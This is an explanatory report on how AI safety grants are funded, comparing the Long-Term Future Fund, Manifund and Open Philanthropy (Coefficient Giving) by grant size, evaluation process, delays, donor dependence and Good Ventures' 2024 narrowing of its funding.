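# Who funds small and large AI safety grants: the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and Open Philanthropy

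## Why small and large grants came from different funders

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Independent researchers and small non-profit organisations do much of this work, and they depend heavily on grants. For several years, individuals and new projects generally applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) for a first grant in the tens of thousands of dollars or, from 2023, sought one on the platform Manifund. Established organisations that needed a yearly budget generally went to Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field.

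### The funders

The LTFF began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good with limited money and time. Donors paid into the fund, and a handful of mostly part-time managers decided who received the money. The fund also covered pandemics and other long-range risks, but the largest share went to AI. EA Funds ran the LTFF alongside three other funds until the LTFF closed in August 2026. By then it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, an average of a little over $40,000 each.

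Austin Chen founded Manifund in 2023. Applicants post their proposals there publicly, and donors either fund a project directly or give a budget to a regrantor, who awards grants on their own judgement. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the platform gave $6 million through 144 grants in 2025.

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Good Ventures still supplies most of its money, though Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from other donors that year.

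### How the funders described the route

By custom, applicants went to funders of small grants before funders of large ones. The evidence for this comes mostly from remarks funders made while arguing for something else. In a fundraising appeal for EA Funds, the LTFF manager Linchuan Zhang, writing as Linch (2023), listed among the organisation's benefits early money that let applicants test their fit for the work and "get ready" to approach funders who specialised in larger grants. Zhang described EA Funds' own range as grants below $300,000.

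Linch (2024) made the clearest statement that Open Philanthropy favoured large AI safety grants, but overstated the point. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, published in December 2024, said that Open Philanthropy's AI safety work tended toward "large grants in the high hundreds of thousands or low millions", so people and organisations with smaller needs would not get money there. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of public grant records to the end of 2024, gives $257,000 as the median Open Philanthropy grant for AI safety, which means half of the grants were smaller than that. Linch was also making the case for donations to the LTFF, and so had reason to emphasise the difference between the two funders.

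In Linch's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question session, Oliver Habryka, another LTFF manager, guessed what would happen if LTFF grantees ignored the custom and applied to Open Philanthropy. He expected most would either wait many months or hear quickly that it had no time for them and that they should try funders like the LTFF. He thought Open Philanthropy might fund a small fraction. Habryka was an outsider to Open Philanthropy, but his guess indicates what a well-informed grantmaker would have advised an applicant to do.

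### How the division began

The LTFF was originally meant to let its first manager, Nick Beckstead, make grants that he could not make through his employer, Open Philanthropy. It did not start out as a fund for small grants. CEA had assumed more generally that managers from GiveWell and Open Philanthropy would easily find good projects that their institutions were reluctant to support.

Beckstead found fewer suitable grants than he expected. In his statement in CEA's *EA Funds* (2018), an update on the platform, he gives part of the reason. Open Philanthropy's own funding in these areas had grown faster than he foresaw, and the main thing he wanted to do but could not do there was increase his existing grants. He could have spent more time looking for other projects, but he thought his main job was a better use of that time, especially as other funders with smaller budgets and more time were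 entering the field. He made his last grants in July 2018 and recommended successors who could not make most of their grants by other means.

That recommendation shaped the later division more than the original premise had. A committee took over and opened an application round. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* report (2019) lists $875,150 in grants to 21 grantees, an average of about $42,000. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal (2023), who had been a manager and then chair of the fund, recalled that it was among the first to make small grants to individuals. She also called it the only "anything, anytime" grantmaker, since it had replaced its fixed rounds with a form that was always open.

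### What it costs to judge a small grant

A funder has to read the proposal, check references, talk to the applicant and do the legal paperwork whether the grant is small or large. Suppose this takes 20 hours of staff time at $100 an hour. It then costs $2,000, which is 10% of a $20,000 grant but only 0.2% of a $1 million grant.

The real sums were at least that far apart. The table compares Bergal's figures for the LTFF's busiest period with figures Manifund collected for 2025, including those for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process then funded by the investor Jaan Tallinn.

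| Funder | Period | Total | Grants | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF | March 2022 to March 2023 | $9.1 million | 263 | $35,000 |
| Manifund | 2025 | $6 million | 144 | $42,000 |
| SFF | 2025 | $34.3 million | 88 | $390,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, main AI fund | 2025 | $324.3 million | 189 | $1.7 million |

Coefficient's mean grant is about fifty times the LTFF's. The two means cover different years, but this matters little, because *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives a mean of $1.67 million for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants up to 2024. But a few very large grants pull the mean upward. The medians in the same survey are only about ten times apart, at $257,000 for Open Philanthropy and $25,000 for the LTFF, and are a better guide to the grant sizes a typical applicant would have encountered.

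If Coefficient had given out its $324.3 million in grants of the LTFF's size, about $35,000 each, it would have made roughly 9,400 grants. The LTFF funded 263 of 878 applications in the year to March 2023. At that acceptance rate, someone would have had to read about 31,000 applications, if that many people had wanted to apply.

The number of staff is less certain. Habryka estimated that the LTFF made about 250 grants a year with around 1.5 full-time equivalents, and at that pace 9,400 grants would need some 56 people. He first estimated that Open Philanthropy made 50 to 100 grants a year with three or four staff. Linch thought both of those numbers were much too low, though he did not object to the LTFF figures. He guessed that Open Philanthropy's programmes on long-term risks made about as many grants as the LTFF, each with 10 to 20 times the money. Habryka agreed that he had underestimated.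 He explained that he had meant only the team that builds up the community of people working on these risks, and raised his estimate for that team to between 350 and 450 grants with seven or eight full-time staff.

At that team's pace, the 9,400 grants would need about 175 people. This estimate is probably closer than one based on the LTFF's pace, because the LTFF's managers generally worked on it between three and ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and the fund was answering many applicants late. For comparison, Manifund estimates that about 75 of Coefficient's staff worked on AI in the autumn of 2026.

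A foundation of this size could have paid either 56 or 175 salaries, but finding the people was difficult. EA Funds reported in August 2023 that it had struggled to hire fund managers and understood that Open Philanthropy had the same trouble, partly because people who were good at the work had other valuable things to do. At that time Open Philanthropy had one person working full-time on grants for technical AI safety. Three years later the money had grown many times over, but staff were still in short supply. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work wrote that "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact is staff time".

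When staff are scarcer than money, small grants fare much worse than a comparison of 10% with 0.2% would show. If the same 20 hours could go to a grant of $35,000 or one of $1.7 million, the small grant would have to do about fifty times as much good per dollar to be the better use of that time. This assumes that a large grant worth making is available and takes no longer to evaluate.

The second assumption is only roughly true. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), a request for proposals (a public call for applications on stated subjects), Open Philanthropy promised to decide small grants on a written plan and a short video call. It warned that larger grants would need further discussion, and grants to start new organisations more checks still. But the effort need not rise nearly as fast as the size of the grant. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve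 an initial $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman was setting up.

A separate small fund eased the problem because other people evaluated its grants. The LTFF's managers mostly worked in the field already and evaluated grants on the side, which kept overheads low. Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's work on building the effective altruism community, wrote in the 2023 update from EA Funds that the small funds had often supported projects that seemed valuable to her team but that it "didn't encounter" itself. Open Philanthropy could pay for this work with a single grant to the LTFF, and it funded the LTFF in this way for some years.

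### Exceptions

Open Philanthropy had funded individuals since at least 2020. Its programme for career development and transition paid for graduate study, unpaid internships and months of independent study, for people at any career stage and in any country. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* lists some recipients. Cecil Abungu received a grant in early 2020 to move from constitutional law into research on AI governance, and a second in late 2021 towards a doctorate at Cambridge. Robi Rahman, a former chemical engineer, received funding for four months of part-time study and internships. The programme did not cap the number of grants, and anyone above its funding bar, the minimum promise it required, could expect support. It passed to the training organisation BlueDot Impact in September 2026. A person who wanted a few months' living costs to change career could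 therefore have applied directly to Open Philanthropy, the largest funder.

The situation was different for research projects, at least until 2025. Bergal, who worked at Open Philanthropy while she chaired the LTFF, said in September 2023 that her employer had no open applications for technical AI safety work. It still supported individuals and groups that it found by other means, but people outside its networks had no application form to fill in.

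Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals invited applications for both small and large grants. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of technical research, and had more available if the proposals were good enough. Applicants began with a 300-word statement. Staff aimed to reply to it within two weeks and to make a decision within roughly two months of applying. Requests could be as small as API credits (prepaid use of a company's AI models) or as large as funding to start a research organisation. Typical grants would range from $50,000 to $5 million. The lower end was well within the range of grants the LTFF made, though still above its average. Open Philanthropy described the request as partly an experiment to find out how much demand there was.

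Policy work remained closer to the old pattern. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, due in January 2026, listed a usual grant range of $200,000 to $2 million a year, although individuals could apply.

The LTFF also made some larger grants. It gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, and $200,000 for a research group under David Krueger at Cambridge. Open Philanthropy's April 2023 grant for SERI MATS was smaller, at $245,000.

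Although the two funders had much in common, few people applied to both. Bergal put the overlap between the LTFF's higher-rated applicants and the applicants to Open Philanthropy's programmes at around 10%. She was speaking for herself and from memory, but her two jobs gave her a better view of both groups than almost anyone else had. Applicants may have sorted themselves by the size of grant they needed, as the custom suggested. But many of the LTFF's best candidates wanted money for technical research, and in 2023 Open Philanthropy had no programme they could apply to. The 10% figure also doesn't measure how many people moved from small LTFF grants to larger ones from Open Philanthropy. It might not include someone who won $30,000 from the LTFF one year and an organisation's budget from Open Philanthropy three years later.

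## How the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund chose small grants

Applicants to the LTFF filled in a form, and a small committee scored the applications. On Manifund, one person with a budget could approve a grant alone, but had to do so in public.

### An application to the LTFF

The LTFF began accepting applications year-round in 2021. EA Funds invited requests from $1,000 to $500,000, and sometimes more. It aimed to decide most within 21 days and all within 42. The application form took less than an hour to complete, according to EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project*.

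The LTFF's managers first rejected applications that were out of scope or clearly too weak. EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund, comparing the LTFF's process with its own, said this screening removed 40% of applications. The share seems to have been lower from January 2022 to April 2023, when the LTFF accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50% of those that passed the screening (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Those rates imply that the screening removed about a quarter.

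The chair assigned each remaining application to one of the part-time managers, who acted as its principal investigator. The investigator read it closely and often interviewed the applicant. Some investigators also read the applicant's earlier work, contacted references or consulted outside experts. The investigator then wrote a short assessment and scored the application from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average was above its threshold. By 2023, most applications were examined by only one manager, and Bergal, as chair, provided the second check.

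The scores were rough, especially for obvious cases, because managers mainly wanted to know whether an application would clear the threshold. One manager guessed that they explicitly calculated cost-effectiveness for only 5% to 20% of grants. Another compared each application with a typical grant at the threshold, so a $60,000 project had to be worth more than three borderline projects costing $20,000 each.

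When managers disagreed, the fund tended to side with whoever was most enthusiastic about a grant. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a request for $99,330 to maintain websites for people entering AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported it, but two others who studied it in detail doubted that it was good enough. One worry was that the team had taken on too many projects. The fund approved the request after a vote. The managers reasoned that a grant one person loves is more likely to be a great success than one everyone mildly likes. Averaging scores can have the same effect, because scores of 5, 2 and 2 average 3 and would pass a threshold of 2.9, while three scores of 2.8 would not.

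Managers also funded people whose ideas they doubted. Habryka recommended $220,000 for a year of alignment research by Alexander Turner despite disagreeing quite strongly with the direction of Turner's work. Habryka thought the work was good for its kind and considered the fund's grants to Turner among its best in recent years.

The investigator also proposed the grant size, which the chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed. For new grantees, the usual guide was 70% of what they could earn for similar work in industry. Someone who could earn $150,000 a year might get about $52,000 for six months. Managers were more willing to cut a request that looked too high than to raise one that looked too low.

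Checks on the grantee then took about a week, and EA Funds paid grants in monthly batches. In 2021 it told applicants that money typically arrived three and a half weeks after approval, or within days if they needed it urgently.

### What passed and what just missed

In August 2023 the fund tried to show donors what their money would buy. Its managers ranked six months of applications by score, worked out how far down the list a given sum would reach, and blended real applications into fictional ones. The table gives examples from the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*

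| Money for six months | Score needed | A grant the fund could then add |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent machine learning graduate to work with a senior researcher for nine months |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD to change research area, after an earlier grant produced little |
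| $10 million | Below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think important |

The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023, when it rose to 2.9 because donations had fallen short. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the first increase would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022.

Zhang described a typical borderline case. A student or recent graduate of a leading university asks for six to twelve months' living costs to work on a research project. A fairly prominent mentor likes the project, but the fund's managers do not. The applicant is clearly able and interested but has not yet achieved anything exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would have passed at a threshold of 2.0 and narrowly failed at 2.5.

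In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published fictionalised versions of applications it had narrowly rejected. In one, a software engineer with seven years' experience at well-known technology companies wanted $50,000 to spend six months moving into AI safety at half their previous salary. In another, a British think-tank fellow in Washington needed about $9,000 for an immigration lawyer to help them qualify for US government jobs. When a reader asked about grants just above the threshold, the fund said they looked much the same. The threshold later fell, and by the spring of 2024 the managers expected to accept applications like these. In November 2024 the fund published another list of borderline cases, ranging from $6,000 for weekend work on interpretability to $175,000 for three years of a PhD.

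### Growth and delay

In 2020, the LTFF funded 34 of 211 applications, or 16%, for about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023, it funded 263 of 878, or 30%. Applications had grown about fourfold, grants almost eightfold and the money awarded sevenfold.

The 30% acceptance rate is lower than the 37.4% in the report by Bergal and colleagues, which covers a slightly longer period. The report's monthly averages imply about 1,190 applications, and the 327 grants it lists would be 28% of those. The 37.4% probably excludes applications that the fund had not yet decided on or that applicants had withdrawn.

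The fund became less reliable as it grew. Its median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, about a week over the target for most applications. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, although Bergal warned that this figure was unstable. The mean is so far above the median that a minority of applicants probably waited for months. One person who applied at the end of April 2023 wrote publicly four months later that the fund had not answered two emails, and a manager apologised.

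Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame, but thought the main problem was how the fund worked. Its part-time managers had no line manager at the fund, so nobody could count on them for regular hours. Under the old system, they could set aside time for each round. Once people could apply at any time, every application had its own deadline, so managers had far more deadlines to meet. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 then removed a large source of money for this kind of work. More people applied to the LTFF, each decision mattered more because money was scarcer, and the aftermath overwhelmed at least one manager.

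Rolling applications spared people from waiting months for a round to open, but by 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) wanted to try rounds again. It promised answers by 31 March to anyone who applied by 15 February, with most of the money to follow in April. Later applications would wait for the next round, but urgent ones could use a fast track with a higher bar. In 2025, after a pause in grantmaking, EA Funds told applicants in its *Evaluation Process Update* that the LTFF was giving priority to registered charities and that everyone else, including individuals, should allow extra time.

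### A regrant on Manifund

Manifund first chooses regrantors, the people who will give the money away. For its 2025 programme, Manifund (2025) offered each regrantor at least $100,000 and named ten of them, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It looked for people with good judgement and contacts who could spend at least five hours a month on the work, and mostly avoided people who already made grants elsewhere.

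A regrantor picks a proposal from Manifund's site or asks someone to write one, and posts the reasons for funding it. Manifund checks that the grant is legal and fits its mission before approving the payment. It can veto any grant but defers strongly to the regrantor. It looks more closely when regrantors fund their own projects. Money can reach the grantee's bank account less than a week after the recommendation.

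By the LTFF's own figures, a successful applicant would typically have waited nearly eight weeks from application to payment. The comparison overstates Manifund's speed, because the week counted for Manifund starts only after a regrantor has chosen the project. The proposal may have been on the site for a long time by then.

By mid-2026, regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. These figures exclude what other donors gave through the platform. The mean regrant was about $15,000, but several regrantors often backed the same project, so the average project received about $25,000.

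The money was less evenly spread than these averages suggest. In the cycle that ran from spring 2025 to mid-2026, eight projects received about $1.1 million of the $2.0 million. The largest sum, $365,000, went to Forethought, which studies how society could manage the arrival of superintelligent AI. Nanda gave $200,000 of it after asking Forethought to apply. Four regrantors gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, the established organisation behind the forum LessWrong. Two of them said Lightcone had trouble getting money from the usual funders. Manifund had advised regrantors to favour small projects within their own networks, but they also filled funding gaps at larger organisations.

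Manifund's main argument for part-time grantmakers is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. Someone who works in the field may know of two or three excellent opportunities that no foundation has seen, while a full-time grantmaker has already funded the best projects they know of and is moving on to weaker ones. The argument is plausible for small budgets but weakens as each part-time grantmaker's budget grows, because they run out of exceptional opportunities too.

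This freedom has some drawbacks for applicants. Arguing for donations to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), Zhang pointed out that no funder has to evaluate a Manifund proposal and that applicants cannot share private information there. Manifund's rules support both points, since regrantors choose what to read and Manifund sends people who need privacy to other funders. Of the LTFF's 327 grantees between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 asked the fund not to publish their grants.

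Manifund does not guarantee that anyone will read an application, which is hardest on people whom no regrantor knows. In 2023, a former LTFF manager complained that grant money moved mainly within existing social circles, with little supervision. Manifund relies on those circles deliberately because its regrantors contribute personal knowledge. The LTFF committed to looking at every application, though this sometimes took months.

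### Whether small grants led to large ones

Manifund's best example is Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. In August 2023 four regrantors gave it $143,200, its first research funding. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had mentored the founder, Jesse Hoogland, and two others added money partly because Hubinger endorsed the group. SFF gave about $455,000 that autumn. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made two grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far.

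Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates what the first grant would have earned if Timaeus had been a company. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and treats the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023 as a single investment round. This gives a return of about 53 times. At that rate, the $143,000 from regrantors would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for all its regranting to date.

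The result depends heavily on the 20% share of the credit assigned to Timaeus. Manifund calls this share conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. A 50% share would give a return of 133 times, and a 5% share would give 13 times. The first grant pays for the whole regranting budget only if Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit.

Manifund also assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of itself every year, but it does not account for later sales shrinking earlier investors' stakes. If Timaeus had sold a fifth each year, the three later rounds would have cut the 2023 stake roughly in half. The return would fall to about 27 times, and the stake would be worth $3.9 million, less than the regranting budget.

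A more basic problem is that the $160 million grant is what Coefficient was willing to spend on Resolution's future work, not a sale price. It does not measure the good that Timaeus has done, or how much of that good depended on the first $143,000.

Manifund's own earlier review, *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025), was more cautious about that last point. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway, and valued the regrant mainly for getting the group started several months sooner. Hoogland agreed that it had sped up the start by months, and was "pretty sure" that the regrantors' public support had also played a significant role in winning money from SFF and others. As a grateful grantee, Hoogland is not neutral, but he took part in those applications. His explanation is also plausible, because SFF could read why Hubinger, whose judgement it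 could assess, had backed an unknown group.

Apollo Research, by contrast, received its large grants first. It launched in May 2023 and had already received about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF when regrantors gave it $335,000, about a sixth as much, between August and December. Its case therefore doesn't support the idea that small grants lead to large ones. Manifund (2026) concedes that the earlier funding makes the grant less exciting, but still lists Apollo among its top successes and estimates a return of about ten times.

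Other cases fit that idea better. Neuronpedia, which builds tools for examining the insides of AI models, began with $2,500 from regrantors and later won grants from the LTFF and SFF. Robert Long received $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million.

In one case, there is a direct link to a larger funder. Two regrantors gave Gavin Leech $9,000 for a survey of AI safety research, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after a staff member read about the project in a Manifund post. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* says Open Philanthropy paid for "the rest", but Richardson's account shows that other donors gave another $12,000.

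Manifund picked all these cases with help from a ranking of its grants that it had asked the AI model Claude to produce. They show that a small grant can come before a large one, but not how often this happens or what would have happened without the first grant. Good regrantors should pick projects that other funders would also like, so some of their choices would have succeeded anyway. A fairer test would compare the funded projects with similar ones that narrowly missed a first grant. The LTFF based its lists of near misses on such projects, but disguised them to protect the applicants. In 2023 the fund was evaluating its past grants for training and career changes, but had no results to publish yet.

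### Projects that another funder has already rejected

Having several funders gives a project more than one chance, which helps when the first funder was wrong. But it also creates adverse selection, because the projects still looking for money include those that earlier funders rejected for reasons they kept private. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants have a serious hidden problem. The first funder finds all 10 and funds half of the other 90. The next funder then sees 55 applicants, and 18% of them have the problem instead of 10%.

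Zhang gave disguised examples from the LTFF in 2023. One applicant presented a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field recognised it as routine. Another had taken an earlier grant and produced no results or explanation. In other cases the managers found credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Some donors had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would do so more slowly, but the LTFF had already rejected them.

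Private doubts can also be mistaken. Zhang was still looking into minor concerns about one applicant when another funder paid for the project without, as far as Zhang could tell, making the same checks. Zhang later became fairly sure that none of the concerns were justified. The managers rejected most applications because they thought the likely benefit was too small for the cost, not because of private doubts.

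Publishing the reasons would solve part of the problem, but it could expose confidential information, humiliate applicants and discourage others from applying. Funders have mostly talked privately instead. By August 2023 the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been sharing information fairly regularly for about a year, though data protection rules stopped them from doing so for most applications. In Linch's question session that September, a manager said the two were also working out how the LTFF could pass on good applications it could not afford to fund, without obliging Open Philanthropy to evaluate them. *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* advises applicants to tell each funder where else they have applied.

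One reader objected to private sharing because an applicant could lose several grants over a single manager's opinion without ever hearing it. Zhang answered that funders should pass on findings about an applicant's character, or about work that others could not see, but not just the fact that a proposal had missed the LTFF's threshold.

Manifund did fewer checks. A team member said in 2023 that Manifund had consulted other funders on two of its first roughly 20 grants, and that such checks were worth the delay only for larger grants, perhaps above $50,000. They also argued that early funders should accept many failures in order to fund a rare success. If one project in 100 does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, funding all of them does 600 units of net good. If instead two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each,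 funding all of them does 1,000 units of net harm. The value of checking therefore depends on how much damage the worst projects can do, which nobody has measured in AI safety.

Manifund's public comments can help later funders by giving regrantors' reasons for their grants. Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship in June 2025 and commented that other funders had overlooked it, so adverse selection was not a concern. But regrantors don't have to explain why they passed over a proposal.

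## How reliance on one large donor strained the small funders

A rejected project has a real second chance only if the next funder decides independently. Until 2023, the LTFF was less independent of Open Philanthropy than applicants may have assumed. Linch (2023) reports that Open Philanthropy provided 40% of the LTFF's funding in 2022 and that the LTFF paid out $12 million that year. If the LTFF's income was similar, nearly $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy.

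Open Philanthropy also paid all of EA Funds' operating costs, about $700,000 a year, and the two organisations shared staff. Bergal became chair of the LTFF in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy two months later. Her manager there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds.

The arrangement gave Open Philanthropy influence over both steps of the usual route, a small first grant and the larger one that might follow. An applicant who had fallen out with the organisation could reasonably worry about both.

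### Why the two funders separated

After FTX's collapse, small projects depended more on Open Philanthropy. In 2023 Open Philanthropy's staff proposed making EA Funds visibly independent, and Parikh agreed.

EA Funds wanted to be free to back work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising. It also hoped that people running small projects would feel able to criticise Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy wanted other grantmakers to cover its blind spots. Both wanted to limit the damage that one organisation's mistakes could do to the other.

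Bergal agreed to step down as chair, and Parikh stopped taking advice from Zabel. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a six-month match. It would add $2 for every $1 that donors gave to the LTFF, up to $3.5 million.

Under the old system, donors could not be sure their money added anything, because Open Philanthropy might respond to an extra $1 from them by giving $1 less. Under the match, it gave more when they gave more. Zabel warned donors not to read the match as a strong endorsement of the fund, because the match was meant to give weight to other people's judgement. Open Philanthropy also refused to match the largest donors, because it did not want EA Funds to replace one dominant donor with another.

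The separation was only partial. Open Philanthropy's staff could still serve as ordinary fund managers. Open Philanthropy also later recommended two grants totalling $602,000 towards EA Funds' operating costs, enough to cover most of a year at the earlier rate of spending.

### The shortfall of 2023

The LTFF needed new donors at a bad time. Donations had been falling for a year, which EA Funds put down partly to weak technology shares and cryptocurrencies. FTX's collapse had also left many other organisations short of money.

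EA Funds estimated that the LTFF could spend $1 million a month on grants above the funding bar it had set in November 2022. It expected donors to give about $120,000 a month. Even with another $240,000 a month from the match, the fund would be short $640,000 a month, or $3.84 million over six months.

A second appeal, written by Zhang, put the shortfall at $4.1 million. Most of the difference was $200,000 for the LTFF's share of EA Funds' operating costs. Zhang also rounded the expected donations down by $20,000, which added another $60,000 to the shortfall once the match was included.

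| Over six months | First appeal | Second appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Planned spending | $6 million | $6.2 million |
| Expected donations | $720,000 | $700,000 |
| Match on those donations | $1.44 million | $1.4 million |
| Shortfall | $3.84 million | $4.1 million |
| Extra donations needed | $1.27 million | $2 million |

The extra donations needed rose much more than the shortfall because the first appeal had not allowed for the cap on the match. At 2:1, every $1 donated brought in $3, so about $1.3 million in extra donations seemed enough to fill a $3.84 million gap. But that would have raised total donations to about $2 million, and matching them in full would have cost Open Philanthropy $4 million, $500,000 over its limit.

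Zhang took the cap on the match into account. The $700,000 in expected donations would use up $1.4 million of the match, leaving $2.1 million. The next $1.05 million in donations would use up the rest, bringing in $3.15 million including the match. Donors would then have to give another $950,000 without a match, for a total of $2 million in extra donations. Without the cap, about $1.37 million would have been enough.

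These figures all depend on the target of $1 million a month. If the LTFF paid out $12 million in 2022, as Linch reports, it was already spending at that rate. Based on Bergal's figure of $9.1 million for the year to March 2023, the target would be an increase of about a third.

The managers were also more confident about the first part of the money than the rest. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, including the match, would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. Many former SERI MATS participants had applied for money to continue their research and could not wait long for an answer. But Habryka had reservations about the LTFF and was unsure how much good it could do with more than about $2 million.

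By 13 September donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, which the match raised to about $3.3 million. Zhang then judged that the LTFF was no longer very short of money for the next six months, although it could still use more. By 21 December donors had given the $1.75 million needed to use up the match, so the fund had at least $5.25 million, about 85% of its target.

The appeal relieved the shortage but did not yet make the LTFF independent. Open Philanthropy supplied two-thirds of the matched money, a larger share than its 40% in 2022, and had made no commitment beyond the six months.

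### Good Ventures leaves some fields

In June 2024, ten months after the LTFF's shortfall, Good Ventures narrowed the range of work it would fund. This affected a project's prospects after its first grant.

Good Ventures said it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It would not close any whole programme, but by default it would not enter new fields in the near term. Habryka later estimated that it gave about $600 million a year through Open Philanthropy. By that estimate, the cuts came to less than $30 million a year, which could still be several times what the LTFF gave away.

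Good Ventures said it had expanded too quickly. Its leaders had to spend time on each new field, and they wanted to concentrate on work they believed in and could follow properly. Good Ventures accepted that it was probably leaving valuable opportunities unfunded and hoped other donors would take them up.

Open Philanthropy's chief executive announced the change to the effective altruism community on 14 June in *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024). He warned that his staff would apply a higher bar to any grant that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention, so projects could miss out on funding even in fields that Good Ventures had not left. He called the reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI safety.

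Neither organisation published a list of the abandoned fields, as Tremlett (2024), in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, pointed out that November. Other people supplied parts of one:

- **Digital minds.** Berger named research on whether AI systems could matter morally. His staff had wanted to explore this field, and Good Ventures did not plan to fund it.
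- **Animals.** The research organisation Rethink Priorities reported that Good Ventures had left work on wild animals and farmed invertebrates, such as shrimp.
- **Lightcone Infrastructure.** Habryka, who runs it, said that it could no longer get Good Ventures' money.
- **Some conservative AI policy work.** Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, wrote about this as lukeprog (2024), in *lukeprog's Quick takes*. Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy.

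Digital minds and AI policy concern AI directly. Lightcone is connected to AI less directly, through LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers publish. Nobody listed technical safety research as a whole, and Moskovitz wrote that AI safety deserved more of Good Ventures' attention.

### Habryka's criticisms and Moskovitz's replies

Habryka and Moskovitz argued about the decision at length in the comments under Berger's announcement. Moskovitz has since deleted his account, so his comments now appear as anonymous. A copy of his profile saved before he deleted it lists ten of them under his name. Others are clearly his because people addressed him by name in their replies.

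Habryka suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying that Tuna and Moskovitz either did not value the work or worried about its effect on their reputations. Lightcone could not get a grant even though it worked on AI safety, a field Good Ventures still supported. He concluded that Good Ventures was excluding particular methods, associations and opinions, and feared that researchers would avoid unpopular questions to protect their funding.

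He also held Open Philanthropy partly responsible for the lack of other funders. It had declined to support his work on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, a programme he had designed to bring in more large donors.

Moskovitz accepted that the cuts were broad. He had tried narrower ones, but he could not get to know every grantee and did not fully trust Open Philanthropy's judgement. He said reputation was not the only reason, because supporting a field also used up his energy, attention and political influence. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time, for example, and said he still was not convinced that it should take resources from chickens, cows or pigs. He would rather someone who believed in the work took charge of it. He also did not want to discover that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed.

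Moskovitz conceded that there was "a chilling effect from my decisions", which he had not intended and would try to reduce. Both men had a stake in the argument, since Habryka's organisation had lost money and Moskovitz was defending his own choices. Moskovitz's concessions are therefore the most useful evidence, and they support Habryka's claims that the cuts went beyond a simple list of fields and discouraged people from speaking freely.

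Some of Habryka's wider claims are weaker. In a comment he labelled as speculation, which Chen reposted in Tremlett's discussion, he listed many people and organisations, including the LTFF, that he believed could not get money from Open Philanthropy. He also wrote that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was even slightly right of centre. Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, replied that this was false but gave no evidence.

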